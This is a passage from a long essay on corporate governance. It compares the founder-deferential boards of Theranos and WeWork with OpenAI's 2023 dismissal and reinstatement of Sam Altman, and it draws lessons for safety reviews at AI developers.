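Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, which sold blood tests, in 2003 and ran it until 2018. Adam Neumann co-founded WeWork, which rented out shared offices, in 2010 and ran it until September 2019. Both founders gained control of most of their company's votes, and their directors mostly let them do as they wished until outsiders intervened. Theranos's directors knew little about laboratories and had a misleading picture of the product, whereas WeWork's were experienced investors and executives who knew about most of the arrangements that later shocked the public.

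### How Theranos reached its launch

In 2008, Theranos's board decided to replace Holmes as chief executive, according to John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018). Two executives had warned a director that her revenue forecasts were unrealistic. Holmes spent about two hours persuading the directors to keep her, and soon afterward she fired both executives.

The SEC (2018), the US securities regulator, described later decisions in a civil complaint against Holmes and the company. In early 2010 Holmes and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the president and chief operating officer, decided to offer blood tests in shops. They were counting on the miniLab, an analyzer that was supposed to run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, but it wasn't ready. The SEC alleged that Holmes nevertheless told the pharmacy chain Walgreens that the miniLab could do about 90% of what a large central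 laboratory could. Walgreens signed a contract that July, and the grocery chain Safeway signed one in September.

In the summer of 2013, Theranos was due to start testing Walgreens customers in September, but its miniLab still couldn't be used on patients. Holmes and Balwani decided to use an older device, the Edison, instead of waiting, though it could perform only one type of test. In July they also asked engineers to modify other manufacturers' machines to work with finger-prick samples, which gave the scientists two months to prepare.

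Adam Rosendorff, who directed the laboratory, testified at Holmes's trial that he had emailed her at the end of August to ask her to delay the launch by a few weeks. It went ahead in September. His position was much like that of the weapons tester in the launch story, except that he plainly asked the person who could grant the delay.

A board would normally expect to approve a move into a new industry, and to hear why its laboratory director wanted to postpone a medical product. According to the SEC, Holmes and Balwani, Theranos's only senior managers, made the decisions together. Between 2013 and 2015 Holmes also received shares with extra votes, which gave her almost complete voting control. George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the board, later testified that the directors never voted because it would have been pointless.

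### What the directors didn't ask

By 2014 the Theranos board included two former secretaries of state (George Shultz and Henry Kissinger), a former secretary of defense, two former senators, a retired admiral, and James Mattis, a retired general. One of the senators, Bill Frist, had been a heart surgeon, and another director, William Foege, was an epidemiologist who had run the Centers for Disease Control. But nobody on the board specialized in laboratory testing. The directors had connections in Washington and their reputations reassured investors, but they weren't well equipped to judge a blood analyzer.

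Theranos's directors depended on Holmes for information. The SEC's complaint describes her as generally responsible for developing the device and dealing with the board. Mattis, one of the directors, testified that he believed Theranos ran its tests on its own machines until he learned otherwise from the press.

A Theranos director didn't need to know chemistry to ask how many of the company's tests ran on its own analyzer. About 12 out of more than 200 did. The company ran another 50 or 60 on modified machines from other manufacturers, and ran the rest on standard equipment or sent them to other laboratories.

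Asking Holmes might not have been enough. The SEC alleged that when Safeway's top lawyer asked about a rumor of technical trouble, Holmes and Balwani assured him there was no problem. A director who asked Rosendorff the same question would probably have got a better answer. To the extent that Holmes deceived the directors, they weren't deferring to her. But they seem to have made little use of their right to question the laboratory staff, and one of them heard from the staff directly.

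### Warnings that reached the top

Theranos employees told Holmes and Balwani directly about unreliable results as they happened, and the two dismissed the concerns or blamed something other than the device. This account comes from Judge Nguyen's (2025) summary of the trial evidence in *USA v. Holmes*, the federal appeals court decision that upheld the convictions.

Erika Cheung, who had joined the Theranos laboratory straight from college, checked its devices by running samples whose correct results she already knew. She testified that about one check in four failed. Theranos didn't test patients on a device that had failed its check, but Cheung saw that passing a check didn't make a device reliable. Suppose every run has a one-in-four chance of going wrong, whichever device performs it. A device that has just passed still has a one-in-four chance of getting the next patient's result wrong,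 and staff who try a second device whenever the first fails will find one that passes about 94% of the time.

Mark Pandori, another laboratory director, objected to how Theranos handled proficiency testing, which federal rules require as a neutral check on a laboratory's accuracy. Theranos ran these tests on other manufacturers' machines but ran patients' samples on its own devices. When staff ran the same tests on both, the results differed enough to make Pandori doubt the Theranos devices.

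Tyler Shultz, a young research engineer, was George Shultz's grandson. In early 2014 he emailed Holmes to complain that the company was ignoring failed quality checks and discarding inconvenient data. Balwani replied scathingly, and Tyler resigned. He and Cheung also took their concerns to his grandfather, who didn't believe them. This is the clearest case of deference on the Theranos board, because George Shultz trusted the founder over two people who worked with the machines, one of them his grandson. He later said his grandson's conduct had made him proud.

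Rosendorff left in November 2014 and became a source for Carreyrou, then a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories in September 2015. The *Journal* published its first investigation in October, about two years after the Walgreens launch. Inspectors visited that fall and found that the laboratory's deficiencies put patients' health in "immediate jeopardy."

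Holmes then hired a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, to respond to the inspectors. He concluded that errors could have affected every Edison result the company had reported, and told Holmes that the devices seemed never to have worked. She blamed the laboratory's procedures. Theranos eventually voided all the Edison results. One patient testified that Theranos had told her she was HIV-positive when she wasn't, and another had received wrong results about her pregnancy.

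### The criminal cases

Theranos's valuation peaked at $9 billion in 2014, according to Scientific American. The company dissolved in 2018. The appeals court treated the defrauded investors as having lost everything they put in. Holmes settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to The Guardian's *Theranos and its founder Elizabeth Holmes charged with 'massive fraud'* (2018). She paid $500,000 and gave up her voting control.

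In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors. It acquitted her on all four patient-related counts it considered and couldn't agree on three others involving investors. She received 135 months in prison. A separate jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those involving patients, and he received 155 months. The court ordered them to repay $452 million. Holmes had testified that she believed in the technology and that she wished the company had listened to Cheung.

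Balwani has asked the Supreme Court to review his convictions. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyer, Coopersmith (2026), argues that prosecutors exploited false testimony about Theranos's work with the military, and that the trial judge never properly tested the reliability of the laboratory directors' scientific opinions. The appeals court had accepted that one investor's testimony was false and that some of the scientists' evidence needed more scrutiny, but decided that neither justified overturning the convictions. The justices were due to consider the petition on September 28, 2026.

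Holmes asked President Trump to release her early, and the request was still pending in late September 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Prison Release After Trump Plea*). According to a notice to her victims, she will move to a halfway house in Texas on August 23, 2027 (Lindsay, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes to Be Released From Prison and Sent to Halfway House*).

### What WeWork disclosed

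WeWork leased buildings long-term, divided them up and rented out the space short-term. In January 2019 the Japanese investment group SoftBank invested at a valuation of $47 billion. The company had lost about $1.9 billion the year before on revenue of $1.8 billion. On August 14 its parent, the We Company, published a prospectus for selling shares to the public, which disclosed what the board had agreed to.

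Neumann's shares carried 20 votes each, while ordinary investors would get one vote per share. WeWork acknowledged in its prospectus that he could control the election of directors, and argued that this aligned his interests with shareholders', according to Fortune's *A Mess Any Way You Look at It* (2019). Because he would hold more than half the votes, the company could also go without the independent pay and nominating committees that stock exchanges normally require.

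Calcalist's *WeWork's Prospectus* explained that each high-vote share would drop from 20 votes to ten if Neumann and his wife Rebekah hadn't given at least $1 billion to charitable causes within ten years. The drop would hardly have affected his control, because he owned roughly a fifth of the company. A sole holder of high-vote shares needs just under 5% of the stock for a voting majority at 20 votes per share, and about 9% at ten.

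WeWork's succession clause applied if Adam Neumann died or was permanently disabled within ten years of the offering. A committee of Rebekah Neumann and two directors would choose the next chief executive, and if neither director was still on the board, she would choose who served with her. Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert at the University of Delaware, said that someone independent should be in charge of succession, but that the family's votes would keep it in control anyway (Lincoln Daily News, *Founder's grip on WeWork may be hard for investors to stomach*).

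Neumann was also on both sides of several deals. He owned stakes in buildings that WeWork rented, and the company owed about $237 million in future rent on those leases. WeWork had lent him money at low interest. It had also given a firm he controlled shares worth $5.9 million for the rights to the word "We." He returned the shares in early September, after the public found out about the deal.

### A board that could have objected

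WeWork's directors came from firms such as SoftBank and the venture capital firm Benchmark, and some had run large companies. They could recognize a conflict of interest in a lease, and they had acted on one at least once. In 2013, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting, Neumann wanted a personal stake in a Chicago building where WeWork planned to rent space. The board objected, and he didn't buy it. The next year he obtained shares with ten votes each, which gave him a majority of the votes. After that, the board let him buy stakes in other buildings that WeWork rented.

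*Corporate Adolescence* (Langevoort and Sale, 2021) treats WeWork as an example of a wider problem with companies that stay private long after they have grown large. Venture investors are supposed to monitor a founder closely until the company is ready to go public or is sold. Langevoort and Sale argue that this system wasn't designed for a company that remains a "startup" for many years. New investors arrive with different aims, and each new valuation makes the founder's judgment look better. Directors concentrate on protecting the investors they represent, although their legal duty is to the company. The company also avoids events that would force it to disclose information, above all a public offering.

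When WeWork tried to go public, investors balked at its losses and governance, and the expected valuation fell to $20 billion, then lower. On September 13 the company cut Neumann's votes from 20 to 10 per share and barred his relatives from the board, as Turner and Tan (2019) reported in *WeWork Cuts Power of Founder Adam Neumann*. It also removed his wife's power to choose his successor. But he kept a majority of the votes, and investors still weren't interested.

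On September 24, 41 days after WeWork published its prospectus, Neumann resigned as chief executive and accepted three votes per share. He lost his majority, because he would have needed more than a quarter of the stock to outvote everyone else. WeWork withdrew the offering on September 30. In October SoftBank rescued the company at a valuation of about $8 billion, 83% below its January valuation. WeWork went public in 2021 and filed for bankruptcy in November 2023.

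Neumann could legally have used his votes to keep his job. But WeWork was running out of cash, and a $6 billion bank loan depended on a successful offering, which his votes couldn't guarantee. The directors could have known earlier nearly everything they learned about him in those six weeks. But they also learned that public investors wouldn't buy shares in a company run on his terms, which removed the main reason for accepting those terms.

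### Why investors tolerate such boards

*Startup Governance* (Pollman, 2019) explains weak monitoring partly by the overlapping roles people have in a startup. A founder is a manager, a director and a large shareholder, and an investor may sit on the board while representing a fund whose interests differ from other shareholders'. These conflicts increase as the company grows and sells new classes of shares. The directors who are supposed to supervise the founder are therefore also negotiating with her and each other.

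Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that investors have a more deliberate reason to be lenient with a founder. A venture fund owns stakes in many companies, and a few huge successes pay for the failures, so it wants each company to take large risks. A founder has nearly all her wealth in one company, so she would prefer to be careful. The fund offers her personal benefits in return for taking the risk: a chance to sell some shares early, job security if the company struggles, and a soft landing if it fails.

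For example, suppose a company can follow a safe plan that will make it worth $200 million, or a risky one with a 5% chance of making it worth $10 billion and a 95% chance of leaving it worthless. The risky plan is worth $500 million on average. A fund with 20 such companies has a 64% chance of at least one success. But a founder who owns a fifth of a single company would give up a guaranteed $40 million and face a 95% chance of getting nothing. If the fund lets her sell $40 million of shares first, she can afford to gamble with the rest.

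The bargain doesn't account for harm to people outside the company. If the risky plan also has a 10% chance of doing $5 billion of damage to them, it imposes $500 million of expected harm in return for $300 million of extra expected value. The investors can't lose more than they put in, so unless the company has to pay for the damage, they have little reason to care about it.

Neumann had reportedly taken out $700 million before the offering, and SoftBank's rescue included an exit package for him worth up to about $1.7 billion, although SoftBank later withdrew from part of it. These fit the early sale and the soft landing, but they also complicate the idea that WeWork's board was deferential. A director who disliked Neumann's property deals but tolerated them to keep the company growing was using his own judgment about what would make his fund money. Replacing him with a braver director might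 not have changed anything, because the next investor would have had the same incentives.

Theranos fits this explanation less well. Its biggest late investors included wealthy families such as the Waltons, rather than venture funds that specialize in medical technology. Broughman and Wansley also assume that founders have to be persuaded to take risks, and there is little sign that Holmes needed persuading.

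### What carries over to AI developers

A board needs directors who understand the product and are willing to use that knowledge. A specialist in laboratory testing on Theranos's board would probably have asked for the proficiency results and noticed which machines had produced them. WeWork's directors understood its business but still gave way to its founder.

Theranos also shows how a company can pass an outside test without the test covering its product. Pandori complained that the company ran proficiency samples on one set of machines and patients' samples on another. Holmes and Balwani also staged demonstrations in which a Theranos device appeared to analyze important visitors' blood while staff ran some of the samples elsewhere on other companies' equipment. An AI developer could create the same problem, even unintentionally, by giving outside testers an earlier version of a model or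 one with stricter safeguards than customers will get. Testers therefore need to confirm that they have the version the company plans to release.

In some ways, outsiders can check AI products more easily than they could check Theranos's Edison, which never left the company's control. Once a developer releases a model, thousands of researchers can test it. They can't do this with a model that a company uses only internally. Release also doesn't help much with dangers that nobody can safely test in public, such as a model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

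AI developers also differ from Theranos in publishing safety frameworks. Theranos kept its methods secret, so an employee who saw something wrong had no public promise to compare it with, while an employee at an AI developer can point to a specific commitment that the company has broken. But WeWork's prospectus shows why disclosure may not be enough. Its terms caused trouble for Neumann because the company needed its readers' money at the time. A safety framework has no equivalent group of readers who can refuse to buy unless the company rewrites it, though a regulator or a large customer might apply similar pressure.

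Investors do not always object to a founder's control. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has kept his voting majority at Meta for years. Pollman (2025), in *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure*, notes that AI raises new questions about how to design companies that can grow quickly while limiting the dangers to society. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit are attempts at this, and Theranos and WeWork had nothing like them.

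The press, regulators and public investors took years to correct both companies. The first *Journal* investigation came two years after the Walgreens launch, and Neumann had majority control for about five years before the public offering exposed him to people who could say no to him. Patients can repeat a blood test and investors can write off a loss, but if a company released a model that helped someone start an epidemic, exposing the board's failure two years later would be much less useful.

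Theranos and WeWork also became famous because they failed, so we can't tell from them how often deferential boards lead to disaster. Suppose two-thirds of highly valued startups have boards that defer to the founder, and deference makes no difference to the risk of scandal. Two scandals picked at random would both involve deferential boards 44% of the time. If deference doubled the risk, the figure would be 64%. Finding deference in both cases is only weak evidence that it makes scandals more likely. Comparing founder-led companies with others requires much larger samples.

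## OpenAI's board and Sam Altman in 2023

At OpenAI, Sam Altman lacked Holmes and Neumann's power to outvote any opponent. A nonprofit with no owners controlled the company, and its directors chose the chief executive. Altman held no direct stake in the business, though he confirmed in court that he had an indirect one through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he once ran, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed him. By late Tuesday the board had agreed to take him back, and three of those four directors were due to leave the board.

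Evidence about these events includes the board's public statement and OpenAI's published summary of a later legal review. Former directors and executives also testified under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, described as based on more than 100 interviews and on internal memos. Some of the sources are anonymous. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes long passages from the article, including many of Altman's replies.

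Testimony under oath can still be mistaken or self-serving. Musk owns a competitor, xAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, now runs another. The former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats when Altman returned. Altman was a defendant, and Musk wanted him removed from his job. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, has since founded his own AI company. But when he testified, he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, so he had financial reasons to avoid harming it.

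The court never decided whether Altman had misled his colleagues. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's advisory finding and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled the question about Altman, because the claims concerned a charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

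### Three allegations about safety

OpenAI and its lead investor, Microsoft, had a joint Deployment Safety Board, a review panel separate from OpenAI's board of directors. The companies set up its procedures in 2021. Microsoft (2023) explained in its response to the UK AI Safety Summit that they had agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or a later deployment. They had used this process on several models, including GPT-4.

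Three allegations from before the dismissal bear on safety, and the evidence for them varies.

| Allegation | Best evidence | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft used an early GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the required review | Reported by the *New Yorker* | When Altman found out |
| OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the directors | Toner's sworn testimony | Whether anyone thought they needed to know |
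| Altman wrongly told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a model from review | Murati's sworn testimony | What the lawyers had told Altman |

The first and third allegations involve different models and different companies, though some accounts treat them as one. In India, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on the public through Bing. The *New Yorker* passage that Mowshowitz quotes calls the system an early version of ChatGPT, and Madhyamam calls it GPT-4. Both describe the same test, and GPT-4 is probably the more exact name because Microsoft later confirmed that Bing's chatbot ran on it.

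The model in Murati's testimony was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced on November 6, 2023. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, identifies it only as one of OpenAI's GPT models. The name "Turbo" comes from the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, in which OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about "the Turbo matter" while discussing a part of his memo that accused Altman of lying to Murati about the lawyers' opinion. Murati's account does not concern India.

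### India and ChatGPT

McCauley reportedly heard about the Indian test by chance, when an employee took her aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. According to the passage in *OpenAI #16*, Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

Microsoft, rather than Altman, skipped the review. Madhyamam adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and that Microsoft didn't tell OpenAI's leaders at the time. Both could be true if some OpenAI staff gave the advice and Microsoft then ran the test without telling the leaders. In that case Altman couldn't have warned the directors beforehand, and the criticism of him depends on whether he had found out by the meeting. The employee's question shows that someone at OpenAI knew, but it doesn't prove that Altman did.

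Whatever Altman knew, the review panel's weakness was that its authority depended on both companies waiting for its approval, and Microsoft was able to let the public use the model without it. The directors also relied on the chief executive to tell them about such incidents. This time an employee told them in the hallway, but a board can't count on employees to do that.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner testified that the directors learned of it from social media and that she was used to the board not hearing about things, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She described this as part of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

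The ChatGPT launch is weaker evidence about safety than it may sound. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and built it on GPT-3.5, a family of models that customers had already been using for months. Hardly anyone expected it to become one of the fastest-growing products in history, and managers could have sincerely thought it too minor to mention to the directors. But if managers alone decide what is important enough to report, the directors can't correct a wrong guess until it's too late, as happened here.

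### Checking the chief executive's word

Murati gave the most detailed account of a leader's word nearly replacing a procedure. In a video deposition that the jury saw in May 2026, she testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, as she understood it, she said he was not.

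By her account, Altman told her that the people who interpret the rules had already found that the rule didn't apply. He hadn't ordered her to skip the review or set aside the panel's decision. If she had believed him, the model would have been released without a review, she would have had a respectable reason for what she did, and nobody would have had to overrule the panel.

Instead she asked Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel. According to Peters, she testified that she confirmed there was "misalignment" between the two men's accounts. To be safe, she made sure the panel reviewed the model.

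Her testimony is strong evidence that the two accounts differed, but weaker evidence of why, because she wasn't describing a conversation she had heard between Altman and Kwon. Altman might have invented the exemption, or he might have mistaken a lawyer's tentative remark for a decision. Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, but this general denial of dishonesty doesn't explain why his account differed from Kwon's.

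Murati didn't need to know which explanation was right to justify a review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unnecessary review causes a week's delay and that skipping a necessary one does as much harm, on average, as a 50-week delay. A review is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model needs one is above 2%. Two senior people contradicting each other about the exemption would put the chance far above that.

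Before she spoke to Kwon, she might have put the chance that the claim was false below 2%, and taking the chief executive's word would then have looked sensible. But a half-hour conversation takes only about an eightieth of a working week. If it reliably exposes a false claim, it is worth having even when the chance of one is as low as 1 in 4,000. A company can therefore trust its leader a great deal and still want people to check. The main drawback is that asking a colleague whether the boss has told the truth can look disloyal.

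The procedure was followed this time, partly because of Murati's position. She was one of the company's most senior executives and could speak to the general counsel directly and send the model to the panel. A junior engineer who heard the same thing from Altman might not have thought it was her place to check. Murati would not have needed to check if exemptions had required a lawyer's signature.

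Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to assume this was true. Schizer said a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion may be sound, but it depends on an assumption that conflicts with Murati's testimony. Sutskever said under oath that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the panel.

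We also know more about whether the review happened than about how good it was. According to Lopatto's (2026) report from the courtroom, Toner testified that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time and compared making AI models to alchemy. We can infer little from Murati's check about how often staff accepted similar assurances without asking, because a witness would have nothing to describe in those cases.

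### Sutskever's memos

By the fall of 2023, Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In his deposition, he said he hadn't planned it, because it wasn't feasible until several people had left the board and most of the remaining directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam." The departures left six directors, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and chairman. The other four all had to agree, since three votes out of six wouldn't have been a majority.

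Sutskever discussed his concerns with the three independent directors: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora. They asked him for supporting evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a separate memo criticizing Brockman.

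Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he felt that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever believed Altman could stop the board from acting, even though he was himself a director and co-founder with a vote equal to Altman's. Sutskever sent the memo to the others in a form that would delete itself, and explained that he was worried about leaks. Mowshowitz attributes the disappearing messages to fear of Altman, which is a reasonable guess, but when Molo pressed Sutskever on what he feared from a leak, he called it "a generalized concern."

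Secrecy protected the plan but weakened the evidence behind it. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and much of what Sutskever wrote was her account of what others had said or done. He didn't ask Kwon about the supposed exemption or Brockman about a claim concerning Brockman's previous job. Nor did he check with the executive whom Murati had cited on Altman's departure from Y Combinator. He said that checking hadn't occurred to him and that he fully believed Murati. The memo suggested other people for the directors to talk to, but he didn't know whether they had done so. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge."

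His reliance on Murati doesn't make the allegations false, and she later repeated some of them under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when asked whether she had perceived Altman as candid by the fall of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "not always." But the directors may have overestimated how many independent witnesses they had, and five complaints from one executive can all be wrong for the same reason.

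Farrow and Marantz found an accumulation of alleged deceptions by Altman, such as offering two people the same job, in Sutskever's memos and in notes that Dario Amodei had kept before he left to co-found Anthropic. They found no single damning item, but some directors concluded that Altman couldn't be trusted with the future of humanity, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026).

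McCauley's testimony helps explain why a pattern of small deceptions would worry a board. She said OpenAI's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority over Altman, who controlled much of their information. A director who catches the chief executive in a false statement about a meeting also has to question his statements about safety tests, which are harder to check.

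OpenAI also had an informal arrangement for removing its leader. According to the *New Yorker*, Altman promised Brockman and Sutskever when he became chief executive that he would resign if they both thought it necessary. All three confirmed the pact existed, but Altman disputed the magazine's description of it as a deal for the job, and Brockman called it an informal offer Altman had made unilaterally. The directors were alarmed when they learned of it. The pact was no use in 2023 because it required Brockman's agreement.

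### From the dismissal to the return

The board said in OpenAI's announcement on Friday that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board," which had hindered its ability to do its job. It gave no examples. It made Murati the interim chief executive and said it anticipated "a seamless transition." It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an executive. He quit within hours, Fortune (2023) reported that day.

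Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house. He says that he at first meant to accept the dismissal and that others fought it, but his phone records show more than 12 hours of calls a day. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup." Her testimony does not establish what was said on the calls. When Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune's (2026) report from the trial.

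OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Her reply shocked some people, but it made sense for a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity rather than to its own survival. The executives' leverage depended on the directors being unwilling to accept the company's destruction, and her reply challenged that assumption. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he was certain that these didn't qualify.

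That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever didn't know who had suggested it. He recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea, that Toner was the most supportive director, and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Murati had begun working to bring Altman back, and within two days the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Sutskever also signed. In the letter, the employees complained that the board had replaced Murati against the company's interests, The Verge (2026) reported.

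Many of the signatories probably didn't know how much of the case against Altman had come from Murati. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision. According to Toner, Murati was watching to see whether the situation would change, and wanted the board to legitimize the dismissal before she would serve. Toner said Murati didn't understand that her own support would have helped to legitimize it.

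Murati disagrees that she was passive. At a conference in June 2026, she said she had always known she needed to provide stability and keep the team together. She believes OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly. Her two positions are compatible, since someone can think a chief executive is hard to work for and also that removing him overnight will wreck the company.

About 91% of the staff signed the letter, but that doesn't mean they all thought the board was wrong about Altman. The directors hadn't explained their decision. Many employees also owned equity that would lose much of its value if the company collapsed. Others who would have been happy to work under another chief executive might have signed once most of their colleagues had, because they didn't want to be left at a company everyone else was leaving. These reasons made little difference to the board,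 because OpenAI would have lost about 30% of its staff if only a third of the signatories had left.

Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it could hire the people who left. Staff and Microsoft both pressed the directors to rehire Altman, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*, and the directors gave way. They had at first used their formal authority against Altman's wishes rather than deferring to him. They lost because they couldn't run OpenAI without the cooperation of people they could neither command nor easily replace. Altman's power came from those people's belief in him, or at least their belief that the others would follow him. This is close to Hamdani and Kastiel's account of superstar chief executives.

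The board's right to dismiss Altman still gave it some leverage in negotiating his return. Altman and Brockman came back without their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost theirs. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

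Any later director who considers dismissing Altman will remember what happened to these four. By Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, that memory could influence the board's decisions for years without anyone making another threat. The directors' own mistakes also contributed to the outcome. Sutskever testified that they rushed because they were inexperienced, and that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. A board that had interviewed the witnesses, secured Murati's public support and given the staff examples of the conduct it objected to might have kept more of the staff on its side. But that preparation would have taken time and involved more people, and Sutskever thought this would let Altman stop the dismissal.

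### A dispute about trust or about safety

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust between him and the old board, and concluded that the old board's November statement accurately described its decision and reasons. They also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2024), the pace of development, or the company's finances.

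The review found that the old board had acted in good faith and within its discretion. It also found that the board hadn't foreseen that the dismissal would destabilize the company and hadn't let Altman respond to its concerns first, as Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal," the review concluded, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The new directors unanimously backed Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board.

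Murati's testimony supports the review on the main point. She said that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related" and that she wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her. She included even the allegedly false statement about the safety review in that description. Toner and McCauley likewise testified about honesty and resistance to oversight rather than about a particular dangerous product. The evidence does not support describing the dismissal as an attempt to stop an unsafe model.

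However, trust and safety are hard to separate completely. A chief executive who gives a false account of what the lawyers decided about a review damages his colleagues' trust and also puts the review at risk. McCauley testified that directors doubted their oversight was meaningful when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. The dismissal could have been about trust, as WilmerHale found, and trust could have mattered so much because the directors expected to need it for safety decisions.

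Besides denying that he lied, Altman testified that he had resisted Musk's 2017 demand for control of a proposed for-profit OpenAI, partly because the founders didn't think one person should control artificial general intelligence, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He answered "I believe so" when asked at trial whether he was completely trustworthy. He acknowledged that people he had done business with had called him a liar. People on a call with the board after his dismissal told the *New Yorker* that when the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, he replied that he couldn't change his personality. Altman said he didn't recall this.

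Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions, because OpenAI published only the summary. OODA Loop (2024) stated that the lawyers had submitted a report. The *New Yorker* later reported that they had briefed directors orally and that OpenAI had released no report. Mowshowitz took the magazine's account to mean that the inquiry had focused narrowly on possible crimes. OpenAI describes a broader inquiry, saying that the firm examined management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, along with others it found itself, and that many employees and current and former directors cooperated. Sutskever confirmed that the lawyers had interviewed him. He said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence but was too removed from the process to judge the investigation.

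Accounts also differ on who heard the findings. Altman told the *New Yorker* he believed every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie." Some directors told the magazine that doubts about the review might require another investigation.

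## How leaders shape safety decisions without overruling anyone

Mira Murati could check what Altman told her about the lawyers because it was a specific claim. Leaders also influence safety decisions without making any claim their staff could check. They set launch dates, divide up computing power, talk about the kind of product they want, and decide whom the head of safety reports to. All of this is ordinary management, but by the time a committee votes on a release, these choices may have determined how much evidence it has and how much trouble a refusal would cause.

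### A launch date set before the tests

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its original Preparedness Framework. Under that framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score was "medium" or lower after safeguards (OpenAI, *GPT-4o System Card*, 2024). OpenAI's leaders had already chosen the launch date, and the company invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet that date, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, republished by the Sun Journal. The testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

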